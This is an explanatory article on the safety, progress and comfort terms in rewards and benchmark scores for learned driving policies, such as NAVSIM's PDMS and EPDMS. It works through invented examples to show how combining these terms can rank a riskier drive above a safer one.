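# Safety, progress and comfort terms in the reward for driving policies, and how a single score can hide regressions

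## What is a driving reward, and how does reinforcement fine-tuning use it?

A driving policy is a learned model that maps sensor data, or a description of the scene, to a vehicle's planned path or controls. Most driving policies begin with imitation learning, in which engineers train a neural network to reproduce the recorded behavior of human drivers. Some then go through reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the policy proposes its own trajectories, a simulator plays them out, and a reward function scores the results.

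*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) defines the reward as a single value that aggregates a set of objectives, which in driving research are mainly safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The score for one objective is a reward term, or sub-score, and the combined number is the scalar reward. The objectives conflict, since a car that never moves rarely hits anything but makes no progress, and combining them carelessly can produce absurd driving. The review describes a case from earlier work by Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the road and the agent receives a small penalty for every moment without progress. If the wait is long enough, the agent gets a higher total reward by crashing into the obstacle than by standing still.

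Nearly all the published evidence on these rewards comes from simulation, and in most of this work a collision means that two boxes overlapped in a computer model of a street.

### Learning from human driving

Imitation learning needs only recordings, which fleets can gather in bulk, and it yields driving that looks human. It trains the policy to stay close to the human's path, but *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that closeness is not the same as safety. When the human brakes hard, a plan that runs a few metres past the human's position may hit the car in front, while a plan that stays the same distance behind it is usually harmless. A squared-error loss penalises both equally. In overtaking, a small sideways deviation can cause a collision but barely increases the loss.

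The recordings also contain almost no collisions from which a network could learn what to avoid, because human drivers seldom crash. Some of the recorded driving is bad. *Plan-R1*, by Tang, Kan and colleagues, reports speeding in over 10% of the training scenes of nuPlan, a large public collection of driving recordings, and uncomfortable manoeuvres or critically short times to collision in some scenes. In one of the paper's test scenes, the recorded human breaks the speed limit, and so do two planners that learned only from human data.

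*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds two more difficulties. The first is causal confusion, where a network that learns correlations may settle on a shortcut, such as continuing the car's recent motion with little regard to the road. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of that name, cites an extreme case from the older nuScenes dataset, where about 75% of the scenes involve trivial straight driving. On that dataset, a network that received only the vehicle's own motion, and no view of the road, predicted the human's path with state-of-the-art accuracy. The second difficulty is compounding error. In training, the network always starts from a place where a human driver was. Once it drives for itself, each small mistake carries it further from such places, into situations that the recordings do not cover.

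Adding a reward seems to help most in situations with few recorded examples. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) describes a policy that learned from over 100,000 miles of urban driving and was tested on scenarios grouped by the likelihood of a collision. Imitation alone did well in the easy groups. Adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards cut failures by more than 38% in the hardest ones. Tang and colleagues also tested whether such gains could be explained by the imitation model being too small. Doubling its size raised its closed-loop score in nuPlan's simulator from 82.81 to 84.94 out of 100, whereas their full fine-tuning method raised it to 90.04.

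### One fine-tuning step

The policy in *Plan-R1* takes a map and the positions of road users as input. It builds a trajectory from a vocabulary of 1,024 half-second motions, much as a language model builds text from word fragments. Fine-tuning uses 100,000 scenarios.

For each scenario, the policy samples four trajectories. It draws each half-second motion from a probability distribution, so the trajectories can differ in when the car brakes or how wide it swings. A frozen copy of the imitation-trained model moves the surrounding road users in response. A set of rules then scores each outcome. Any collision or departure from the drivable area sets the reward to zero through a multiplying term called a gate. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted sum of terms for time to collision, speed limit, comfort and progress.

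Next comes the comparison. Tang and colleagues build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics. GRPO measures each sample against the others from the same scene:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of trajectory $i$, $G$ is the number of trajectories in the group, and $A_i$ is the advantage. Suppose the four rewards are 0, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the first trajectory ended in a crash. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are roughly −1.70, 0.28, 0.57 and 0.85. The update makes motions with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, with a stronger push the further the advantage is from zero. Rewards are compared only within the group, so a mediocre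 trajectory gets a positive advantage whenever the others are worse.

*Plan-R1* changes this plain version in two ways. It computes a reward at every half-second step and, for each step, adds up the normalised rewards from there to the end of the trajectory, so a motion that leads to a later crash is also penalised. Tang and colleagues also divide by a fixed constant instead, because dividing by the standard deviation weakened the signal from rare collisions.

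Left unchecked, the procedure could push the policy towards any odd way of driving that the rules happen to grade well. The training objective therefore includes a penalty on drift. In simplified form, the update maximises the average, over trajectories and steps, of

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,A \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

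The fraction compares the probability of a motion under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that sampled it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the updated policy and the frozen imitation-trained model, which is zero when the two assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. Tang and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 1 for its weight, $\beta$, and settled on 0.1. Very low values let the policy stray from the starting model and generalise worse, while very high values prevented it from becoming safer. The penalty discourages changes to all of the starting model's behaviour, including its speeding as well as its smooth steering.

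A group of four samples is small for GRPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with many samples per prompt, because it calculates each sample's advantage only by comparing it with the others in its group, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64. For driving, Tang and colleagues found no benefit from increasing the group size from four to six. Groups of six scored 89.35, compared with 90.04 for groups of four, and needed 50% more memory.

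Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, trains a value function alongside the policy to predict the expected reward. It measures the advantage against that prediction, whereas GRPO measures it against the group average. When used for language models, PPO also usually subtracts the drift penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss.

Gao and colleagues used PPO to train a camera-based policy in photorealistic reconstructions of recorded streets. They alternated reinforcement learning steps with imitation learning steps to keep the policy close to human behaviour. They report a collision rate about a third that of imitation-based methods in reconstructed scenes not used in training.

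### The test beds

In closed-loop simulation, the policy's actions change the scene it observes next, so its errors can accumulate. In open-loop scoring, the policy plans once from a recorded moment, and its plan does not affect any later observation. Most published results on driving rewards come from a few test beds, which differ in how much the policy's actions affect what it observes next.

| Test bed | What the policy receives | What the simulator runs | Other vehicles | Main score |
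|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Exact positions of road users, map | 15 seconds, with replanning | Replayed or reactive | Closed-loop score (CLS) |
| NAVSIM version 1 | Real camera and lidar data | One 4-second plan | Replayed | PDMS |
| NAVSIM version 2 | Real data, then synthetic views | 4-second plans in two stages | Reactive | EPDMS |
| CARLA (Bench2Drive routes) | Computer-generated sensor data | A whole short route | Simulated, interactive | Driving Score |

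Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues built nuPlan from 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) lists nuPlan's three official scores: open-loop, closed-loop with replayed traffic, and closed-loop with reactive traffic. The closed-loop simulator gives the policy exact positions and a map, so it tests planning but not perception.

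NAVSIM tests both, on real sensor data from the same recordings. The policy sees the scene once and commits to a four-second plan. Much everyday driving is too easy to separate good policies from bad ones, so the benchmark excludes scenes in which holding speed and heading scores above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also excludes scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8, which is often a sign of faulty labels. This filtering cut the average score for holding speed and heading from 79% to 22% and left about 103,000 samples for training and 12,000 for testing. *NAVSIM* warns that a high PDMS does not always imply a high closed-loop score, because with a single plan, errors have no time to compound and other drivers have no chance to react. It recommends CARLA as a complement.

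Version 2 recovers part of what scoring a single plan misses. Before testing any policy, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, rendered synthetic camera views from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds, up to 2 metres to either side and at 5-metre intervals along the road. The policy plans first from the real view and then from the synthetic ones. Synthetic views close to the end of its first plan count most, and the final score is the product of the scores from the two stages. Across 83 planners, this score had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, against 0.83 for single-stage scoring. However, nuPlan is itself a simulator, and the comparison left out the terms for traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort, which nuPlan does not support in closed loop. The correlation is therefore no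 evidence about extended comfort, one of the two comfort tests in EPDMS.

Published EPDMS figures also come from two procedures. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), results on the navtest test set use only the first stage, while results on the navhard set use both stages.

CARLA is a graphics-based simulator. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) calls such simulators essential for policies that drive from sensor data, because benchmarks made from real recordings are either open-loop or give the policy perfect perception. The Bench2Drive benchmark, which runs in CARLA, has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one safety-critical scenario. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) defines the Driving Score as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian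 and 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. It has no comfort term. Small changes in protocol can affect the score considerably. The policy Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 when driving too slowly counts as an infraction, and 73.86 under rules that report speed separately and relax the time limit.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

In replayed traffic, every other road user repeats its recorded movement, whatever the tested vehicle does. If the policy brakes where the human driver kept going, the car behind may drive into it. Reactive traffic avoids some of these false collisions. In nuPlan and NAVSIM version 2, reactive vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that adjusts a vehicle's speed to the traffic ahead. In nuPlan, they also keep to the centre of their lane. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements.

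The choice of traffic also matters in training. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a policy that initially scored 82.81 on nuPlan's reactive test. It reached 87.44 after training against replayed traffic and 90.04 after training against the frozen model that responds. They conclude that replay provides limited benefit, which seems a little harsh, since it raised the score by 4.63 points, compared with 7.23 for the responsive model.

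Reactive traffic can also be unrealistic. *nuPlan-R* (2025) describes an IDM vehicle that forces its way through a junction without yielding to the tested car. Its experiments replaced the IDM vehicles with learned ones. On one test set, the score of the recorded human trajectory rose from 75.86 to 94.25, although the trajectory was the same. On that set, the score of a planner that follows the IDM fell from 72.42 to 70.75.

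### Two versions of one policy

A single score can rise even when a policy collides more often. In an invented example, a team fine-tunes version A of a policy into version B and runs both through the same 1,000 simulated scenes. A scene with a collision scores zero, and any other scene scores between 0 and 1 for progress, safety margin and smoothness. Version A collides in 10 scenes and averages 0.86 in the others, for an overall score of 85.1 out of 100. Version B collides in 14 scenes and averages 0.89 in the others, for an overall score of 87.8.

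A leaderboard would rank B first, although B has 40% more collisions. The four extra crashes lowered its score by about 0.4 points, while better driving in the remaining scenes raised it by about 3. A drop in one dimension relative to an earlier or competing version is called a regression. The total score hides this one even though a collision already carries the heaviest penalty the formula allows. The open questions are whether actual training runs produce such trades, how the reward allows them, and which training and testing methods would prevent or reveal them.

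## How are safety, progress and comfort measured?

A policy's measured collision rate depends on what the simulator counts as a collision, and its progress and comfort scores also depend on how those terms are defined. NAVSIM's terms are used as training rewards as well as test scores, so their definitions also affect what a policy learns to do.

NAVSIM computes its terms from a simulated four-second drive rather than from the raw plan, because a plan is a series of future positions that a real car might be unable to follow. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) describes how the simulator interpolates the plan to ten steps a second, and a controller computes the steering and acceleration that a simple model of a car needs to follow it.

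### Collisions, road edges and near misses

No at-fault collision (NC) detects collisions as overlaps between two boxes but counts only those the policy caused, because replayed road users cannot get out of the way. Dauner and colleagues blame the policy if its car hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or has a side collision while in an intersection or across more than one lane. They do not count collisions where another car hits the tested car from behind or where the tested car is standing still.

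NC is 1 if there is no at-fault collision and 0 if the car hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. A single at-fault collision with a static object, such as a traffic cone, gives 0.5. A parked car counts as a vehicle, so hitting one gives 0.

Under the fault rule, a policy can brake for no reason, get hit from behind and keep its full NC score. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that the benchmark gives little importance to the scene behind the vehicle. A planner that used only forward-facing cameras reached a PDMS of 83.8, compared with 84.0 for one with eight cameras around the car, and *NAVSIM* suggests that the fault rule partly explains the small difference.

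Drivable-area compliance (DAC) is 0 if any corner of the vehicle's bounding box leaves the lanes, intersections and parking areas on the map, and 1 otherwise. A corner a few centimetres over the kerb therefore scores the same as a car that has left the road entirely. The box is slightly larger than the car, so sound driving can fail the check. Before scene selection for NAVSIM, the recorded human drivers passed DAC in 97.0% of scenes and NC in 99.4%. Dauner and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the oversized box and to wrongly placed boxes around other road users. In the selected training and test scenes, the human drivers pass both checks every time.

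Time to collision (TTC) is meant to catch near misses. At each step of the drive, the simulator projects the car forward at its current speed and heading, in increments of 0.3 seconds, and checks whether it overlaps with another object. It ignores some overlaps, such as those with objects behind the car. TTC is 1 if the shortest time to an overlap stays above 0.9 seconds throughout the drive, and 0 otherwise. At 10 m/s, a car heading straight for a stationary obstacle fails once the gap shrinks to about 9 metres.

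*iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a planner trained to predict NAVSIM's scores, gives the limit as 1 second instead. The two limits should produce the same results in practice, because the simulator only checks for overlap in 0.3-second steps (0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and so on). Under either limit, the car fails if the overlap is at 0.9 seconds and passes if it is at 1.2.

### Traffic rules in version 2

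The first NAVSIM score has no term for red lights, oncoming lanes or speed limits. Dauner and colleagues tried to include such terms but found technical problems or little effect. Their traffic-light check often flagged human drivers for running a red light when the light was green, because software fills in some of nuPlan's light labels.

Version 2 adds three terms, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Supplementary Material for: Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define as follows.

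Driving direction compliance (DDC) measures how far the car travels with its centre in an oncoming lane, outside intersections, within any one-second window. The score is 1 below 2 metres, 0.5 from 2 to 6 metres, and 0 from 6 metres up. Because the window lasts one second, these thresholds are in effect speed limits of 2 and 6 m/s. A car that drives in the oncoming lane at 1.5 m/s for the whole four seconds therefore scores 1.

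Traffic light compliance (TLC) is 0 if any corner of the car enters a zone controlled by a red light, and 1 otherwise.

Outside intersections, lane keeping (LK) is 0 if the centre of the car stays more than 0.5 metres from the nearest lane centreline for more than two seconds continuously. This allows a quick lane change but penalises a slow one. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a car changing lanes must travel 2.5 metres sideways outside both half-metre bands, so it must average at least 1.25 m/s sideways to pass. Cao and colleagues treat lingering between lanes as unsafe, although a car can also fail LK on an empty road.

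EPDMS, the version 2 score, still has no term for the speed limit, unlike the reward in *Plan-R1*.

### Progress

To compute ego progress (EP), NAVSIM divides the distance the car covers along the centreline of its route by the distance that a reference planner, PDM-Closed, could safely have covered in the same scene. PDM-Closed is rule-based and has access to the exact map and the positions of other road users. It tries five target speeds, from 10% to 100% of the speed limit, on each of three paths: the centreline and a line one metre to either side. It then simulates and scores these fifteen candidates to choose one.

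$$\text{EP} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{distance covered by the policy}}{\text{distance covered by the reference}}\right)$$

EP never falls below 0. NAVSIM discards low or negative values when the reference distance is under 5 metres, which can happen in stopped traffic.

This ratio can be the same for different shortfalls in metres. Suppose the reference covers 40 metres on an open road and the policy covers 30, while in slow traffic the reference covers 8 metres and the policy covers 6. EP is 0.75 in both scenes, although the policy fell 10 metres behind in the first and 2 metres behind in the second. Using a ratio stops long, fast scenes from dominating the average, but it also makes a metre in the slow scene count five times as much as a metre on the open road. Driving further than the reference does not raise EP.

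The choice of reference also affects what training rewards. The recorded human drivers score only 87.5% on EP in the navtest scenes, so imitation alone cannot earn a full score, as *NAVSIM* points out. Including EP in the reward can encourage a policy to drive further in four seconds than the human did. The EP scale also changed after the benchmark's first competition, when an update corrected how PDM-Closed selects its trajectory and so changed the number by which every policy's distance is divided.

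Other training setups define progress differently. When Guo and colleagues trained their planner for the Bench2Drive routes in CARLA, they divided the distance it drove by the distance an expert drove, and took the reciprocal of any ratio above 1. Driving 25% further than the expert therefore scores 0.8, the same as driving 20% less, whereas the longer drive would get the full progress score in NAVSIM.

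### Comfort

The comfort test (C) in the first NAVSIM score checks the drive against limits on how hard the car accelerates, brakes and turns. Some limits apply to jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt, and others apply to yaw, the rotation of the car as it steers. C is 0 if the drive exceeds any limit at any step, and 1 otherwise. According to Dauner and colleagues, the limits come from nuPlan, whose developers based them on human driving. Guo and colleagues list the values.

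| Quantity | Limit in C and HC | Limit on the difference between two plans in EC |
|---|---|---|
| Forward acceleration | 2.40 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² (linear acceleration) |
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² | included in linear acceleration |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² | none |
| Forward jerk | 4.13 m/s³ | 0.5 m/s³ (linear jerk) |
| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ | none |
| Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s | 0.1 rad/s |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² | 0.1 rad/s² |

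The limits are generous. The sideways acceleration limit is about half of gravitational acceleration, so a car can take a bend of 15-metre radius at 31 km/h. The braking limit allows a car to stop from 50 km/h in about 3.4 seconds. C therefore rules out harsh driving without requiring a smooth ride, and almost every planner scores close to 100% on it.

C also covers only the plan, not the driving before it. In version 2, history comfort (HC) replaces C. HC adds the last 1.5 seconds of the human's recorded driving to the start of the plan and applies the limits to the whole, which exposes a rough takeover. Cao and colleagues show a plan that is smooth on its own but exceeds the yaw acceleration limit when control passes from the human to the policy.

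Extended comfort (EC) compares two plans that the policy makes at successive moments. Both cover some of the same future, and for that overlap the test computes the root-mean-square difference. For acceleration this is

$$d_A = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_{\text{new},t}-a_{\text{old},t}\right)^2}$$

where $T$ is the number of time steps in the overlap, and $a_{\text{new},t}$ and $a_{\text{old},t}$ are the accelerations that the new and the old plan give for the same moment. The test does the same for jerk, yaw rate and yaw acceleration, and EC is 1 only if all four differences stay below the limits in the right-hand column.

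Suppose the old plan holds a steady speed and the new one brakes gently at 1 m/s² throughout. Both pass C easily, but their accelerations differ by 1 m/s², which is above the limit of 0.7, so EC is 0. A policy that kept changing its plan this way would give an unpleasant ride even if each plan were smooth. However, EC also fails justified changes, such as the right response to a pedestrian who steps into the road between the two moments.

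### Yes/no terms, graded terms and rewards at every step

Six of the nine terms in EPDMS can only be 0 or 1. NC and DDC can also be 0.5, and only EP varies continuously, so percentages in a results table mean different things. A TTC of 95% means that the car came too close to something in 5% of the scenes, but it doesn't show how close. An EP of 95% may mean that the policy fell slightly behind the reference in every scene, or far behind it in a few.

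Yes/no terms are easy to interpret, and a policy cannot make up for a violation by driving carefully for the rest of the scene. However, these terms do not reward the policy for keeping a margin. A time to collision of 1.2 seconds scores the same as one of 5 seconds, while every extra metre can raise EP, so the best-scoring drives tend to stay just inside the limits.

*FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran into this problem. It trains a model to generate trajectories that match a requested set of scores, then requests high scores at test time. In the plain version of the method, requesting a higher score made the driving worse overall, because the model planned aggressively and broke the hard limits to make more progress. *FlowR2A* therefore replaced the yes/no values for TTC and DAC with values for each time step, giving the projected time to collision for TTC and whether the car was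 on the road and on its route for DAC. It also added a little random noise to EP and the total score during training so that the model would rely less on their exact values. Together, the two changes balanced progress against the limits better. The scores are inputs to the model here, so the result does not show that per-step values would help equally if used as a reward in reinforcement learning.

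However, rewards in reinforcement learning are often computed step by step. *Plan-R1* computes its reward every half-second. GigaFlow, which trains driving policies by having many copies of them drive together in simulation, also computes its reward at each step. One 2026 reimplementation of GigaFlow's reward uses a coefficient of 3.0 for collisions and 0.05 for comfort. If the comfort penalty applies at each uncomfortable step and the collision penalty applies once, sixty uncomfortable steps reduce the reward as much as one collision. At ten steps per second, that is six seconds of rough driving.

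A reward of this kind accounts for duration, so it penalizes two seconds of harsh braking twice as much as one second, whereas C treats a single step over the limit the same as forty. However, the balance between the terms depends on the size of the step. If the engineers halve the step and leave the coefficients alone, the penalty for the same rough ride doubles, but the penalty for a crash doesn't change. Three seconds of rough driving would then carry the same penalty as a collision. The sum also grows with the length of the drive, so it is harder to compare between scenes than a score from 0 to 1.

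Bench2Drive's comfort measure falls between these designs. It divides a drive into segments, checks each against limits on acceleration, jerk and yaw, and reports the fraction that pass. One rough moment therefore lowers the score without reducing it to zero.

A precisely defined term does not necessarily predict good driving. Guo and colleagues took 20 checkpoints of their planner, saved at different points in training, and compared their scores on replayed traffic with their results in CARLA, where other vehicles react. Checkpoints that scored better on progress tended to drive better in CARLA, but those that scored better on collisions, TTC or comfort tended to drive worse. Guo and colleagues suggest that replayed road users distort the safety terms because they never react, and that Bench2Drive's many emergencies require abrupt braking. The evidence is thin, since all the checkpoints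 come from two variants of one planner and were saved after training had settled, but it suggests that small gains on a replay-based safety term deserve some suspicion.

### The human-reference filter

Version 2 excuses the policy from a term if the recorded human driver failed it in the same scene. Cao and colleagues define the filter for a term $m$ as

$$\operatorname{filter}_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(\text{human}) = 0 \\ m(\text{policy}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

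They give two cases in which it helps. In one, a truck hides a traffic light that the dataset wrongly labels as red, so the human driver appears to run it, as would any policy that correctly drives on. In the other, the human takes a narrow turn close to a parked car. The turn is safe, but the car briefly points at the parked one, and TTC drops to 0.

The filter probably made the traffic-light term usable, since false violations had kept it out of version 1. The filter can also hide real failures. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that human driving is not always a gold standard for safety and that the filter could overlook important cases.

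The formula also doesn't check whether the policy failed a term for the same reason as the human. If the human scored 0 on TTC for passing close to a parked car, a policy that nearly hits a cyclist in the same scene still gets full marks for TTC. The filter applies only when the human scored exactly 0, so a human score of 0.5 leaves the policy's score unchanged.

How much this matters depends on the test set. Navtest includes only scenes where the human trajectory has a PDMS of at least 0.8, and a trajectory that fails NC, DAC or TTC cannot score that high. The filter should therefore almost never excuse a failure on these three terms in navtest. It can apply more often to driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and the comfort tests, which the selection either did not check or did not require.

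### Different scores called EPDMS

Two different formulas share the name EPDMS, and scores from one cannot be compared with scores from the other. The name first appeared in the paper on Hydra-MDP++, a planner from 2025 whose scoring code was not public. Cao and colleagues rebuilt the score's terms from the paper's description and changed several of them. The original LK fails a car for any momentary departure from the centre of the lane, while their version allows departures of up to two seconds. They also changed the weights of LK and EC, added HC and introduced the human filter.

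A corrected evaluator later replaced an earlier one for version 2, so some published scores are not comparable with newer ones even though the formula is the same. Cao and colleagues warn that smaller differences can also affect the results, such as switching the human filter on or off or using a newer version of NumPy, a standard library for numerical work. They therefore ask researchers to submit to the official leaderboard and discourage self-reported navtest scores computed without the second stage.

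Researchers still report such scores. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), for example, takes its main navtest figures from the official one-stage scorer but computes another breakdown with its own replay. In the navtest comparison by Li and colleagues, one planner has an EPDMS of 83.1 but no value for EC, although EC is part of the formula. By contrast, the Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source software for self-driving vehicles, reports an EPDMS from its own implementation only when every required sub-score is available.

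A difference of a point or two between papers therefore says little unless both used the same evaluator, filter setting and number of stages.

### One drive, term by term

An invented example shows how the terms work together. A car is on a two-way street with lanes 3.5 metres wide, and a parked van 12 metres ahead blocks most of its lane. The policy takes over from a recorded human driver, who has slowed to 5 m/s and is still braking at 2 m/s². The policy plans to stop braking at once, hold 5 m/s, move 2 metres to the left within 2.4 seconds and stay there to pass the van. Half a second earlier, it had still planned to stop behind the van. In the recording, the human took the same detour at about the same speed but eased off the brake gradually.

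| Term | What the simulator finds in the policy's drive | Policy | Human | After filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DAC | All four corners stay on the road | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TTC | The car turns away early enough and never points at the van from within 0.9 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DDC | Its centre is in the oncoming lane for over a second at 5 m/s, so it covers 5 metres there in one second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
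| TLC | No traffic light | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LK | It is more than 0.5 metres from any centreline for about three seconds | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| EP | It covers 20 metres, and the reference stops behind the van after 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C (version 1 only) | Sideways acceleration peaks at about 2.2 m/s², and every other value is within its limit | 1 | 1 | not used |
| HC | Braking stops within 0.2 seconds, which gives a jerk of 10 m/s³ at the takeover | 0 | 1 | 0 |
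| EC | The old plan brakes and the new one does not, a difference of about 1.7 m/s² | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The filter removes the policy's penalty for leaving the centre of its lane but not for entering the oncoming lane, although the human did both. If the human had passed the van at 7 m/s, the human's DDC would have been 0, and the policy's score would have risen from 0.5 to 1 with no change in its driving.

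EP is 1 because the reference planner never moves more than a metre from the centreline, so it cannot get around the van. A policy that stopped behind the van after 9 metres would score 0.9 on EP, almost as much as the one that got past it.

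## How are the measures combined, and what trades does the formula accept?

A policy that drives further but passes closer to other cars scores better on progress and worse on safety. Training on both terms, or ranking policies by both, requires a rule for how much progress makes up for a given loss of safety. The formula that combines the terms sets this rule, even if its designers never worked it out.

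### Sums, gates and products

The simplest rule is a weighted sum,

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the score for term $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Most of the rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed in 2024 just add up the terms, with no weights to put safety ahead of progress. Other designers tune the weights by hand, although they have little to guide them and the best weights may differ from one manoeuvre to the next.

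When a reward is a weighted sum, the exchange rate between two terms is the ratio of their weights. That rate stays the same however severe the violation, so enough progress can make up for any violation. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the reward that accompanied the CARLA simulator in 2017. It adds 1 for every metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. By that description, wrecking the car subtracts only as much reward as 0.02 millimetres of progress adds.

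A sum can at least account for a collision's severity. One reward in both reviews multiplies the collision penalty by $v^2 + 0.5$, where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. The penalty is therefore 67 times as large at 10 m/s as at 1 m/s.

Gates stop progress from making up for a collision in the same scene:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = \prod_j g_j \times \frac{\sum_k w_k\, r_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

As long as every gate $g_j$ is 1, the reward behaves like a weighted sum. Once any gate is 0, the reward is 0 whatever else happens in the scene. Zero is also the lowest possible reward, so a scrape at walking pace gets the same reward as hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h, and a second collision in the same scene does not lower the reward further.

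A full product multiplies all the terms:

$$R_{\text{prod}} = \prod_k r_k$$

Trades are now proportional, so doubling one term makes up for halving another. If any term is zero, the whole reward is zero.

The table applies the three forms to five invented drives. The gated column uses NAVSIM's weights of 5 for TTC, 5 for progress and 2 for comfort. The sum uses the same weights, plus a weight of 5 for avoiding collisions, and divides by 17.

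| Drive | Weighted sum | Gate times weighted average | Full product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full progress and a smooth ride, but an at-fault crash | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Full progress and a smooth ride, but a near miss | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Full progress, no danger, but a rough ride | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Half the progress, otherwise faultless | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Standing still | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0 |

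If all the terms are yes/no and are multiplied together, a rough ride scores zero, the same as a crash. Designers who multiply everything therefore tend to use graded terms with a minimum above zero. *Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) uses such a reward to train a planner from recorded driving. At each tenth of a second, the reward is progress multiplied by factors for road area, lane position, direction, speed, time to collision and comfort. Comfort can at most halve the reward, while each of the other factors can cut it by up to 90%. The time-to-collision factor is graded between 0.5 and 3 seconds, so unlike NAVSIM's TTC, it rewards keeping a larger margin.

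The reward is a product of terms minus penalties for critical situations. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area at any point in a 3.2-second plan, the whole plan gets −5.

Strict priority orders avoid exchange rates altogether, but neither of the NAVSIM scores uses one.

### The PDMS and EPDMS formulas

Both NAVSIM scores use gates and a weighted average. The formula for version 1 is

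$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NAVSIM computes this score for each scene and then averages the scores over all scenes. The weights come from a 2023 nuPlan competition and from PDM-Closed, which scores its own candidate trajectories with the same formula.

*NAVSIM* calls the weights reasonable and robust because the top three entries in its 2024 competition would have kept their ranks under equal weights. The competition had 463 submissions from 143 teams, so three unchanged ranks are limited evidence even about the leaderboard. They are weaker evidence about training, because the test only rescored existing policies, and a policy trained with different weights might learn to drive differently.

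Version 2 has four gates and five averaged terms:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\text{TLC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

Each term passes through the human-reference filter before entering the formula. The weights of progress and TTC in the average each fall from 42% to 31%, while the weight of comfort rises from 17% to 25%.

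The two formulas can rank the same drives in opposite orders. The car that swerved around a parked van in the earlier example passes every test in version 1, so its PDMS is 1. In version 2, it fails both comfort tests and gets 0.5 for driving in the oncoming lane, so its EPDMS is 0.5 × 12/16, or 0.375. A car that stopped smoothly behind the van, with an EP of 0.9 and full marks on everything else, would score 0.96 in version 1, slightly below the swerving car, and 0.97 in version 2, well above it.

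### Trades within one scene

*NAVSIM* does not publish exchange rates between its measures. The figures from here to the end of the comparison across scenes were calculated from its formula and published sub-scores, and are not results reported in any paper.

In PDMS, failing TTC lowers the score by 5/12, as much as making no progress. A car that covers the full reference distance but has a near miss therefore scores 7/12, or 0.583, the same as a car that stands still for four seconds with no violation. In version 2, both score 11/16, or 0.688.

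Failing the comfort test lowers the score by 2/12, the same as a 0.4 drop in EP. A rough drive therefore scores higher than a smooth one if it goes farther by more than 40% of the reference distance and the two are otherwise equal. In version 2, a drive that fails both comfort tests would have to go farther by more than 80% of the reference distance.

The formula can also rank a near miss above a safer action, because the safer action can lose points for both progress and comfort. Suppose a van pulls out and the policy can either brake hard or slip past. Braking hard avoids the near miss but fails the comfort test, and the car covers only 30% of the reference distance, so the score is (5 + 1.5 + 0)/12, or 0.54. Slipping past smoothly at full speed, with a near miss, scores 0.58.

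The definition of EP makes this outcome less common than it looks. PDM-Closed would usually slow down for the same van, which shortens the reference distance. If the reference covered 12 metres and the braking car covered 9, the car's EP would be 0.75 and its score 0.73, well above the near miss's score. The trade is therefore most likely where the reference planner found a safe way through and the policy did not.

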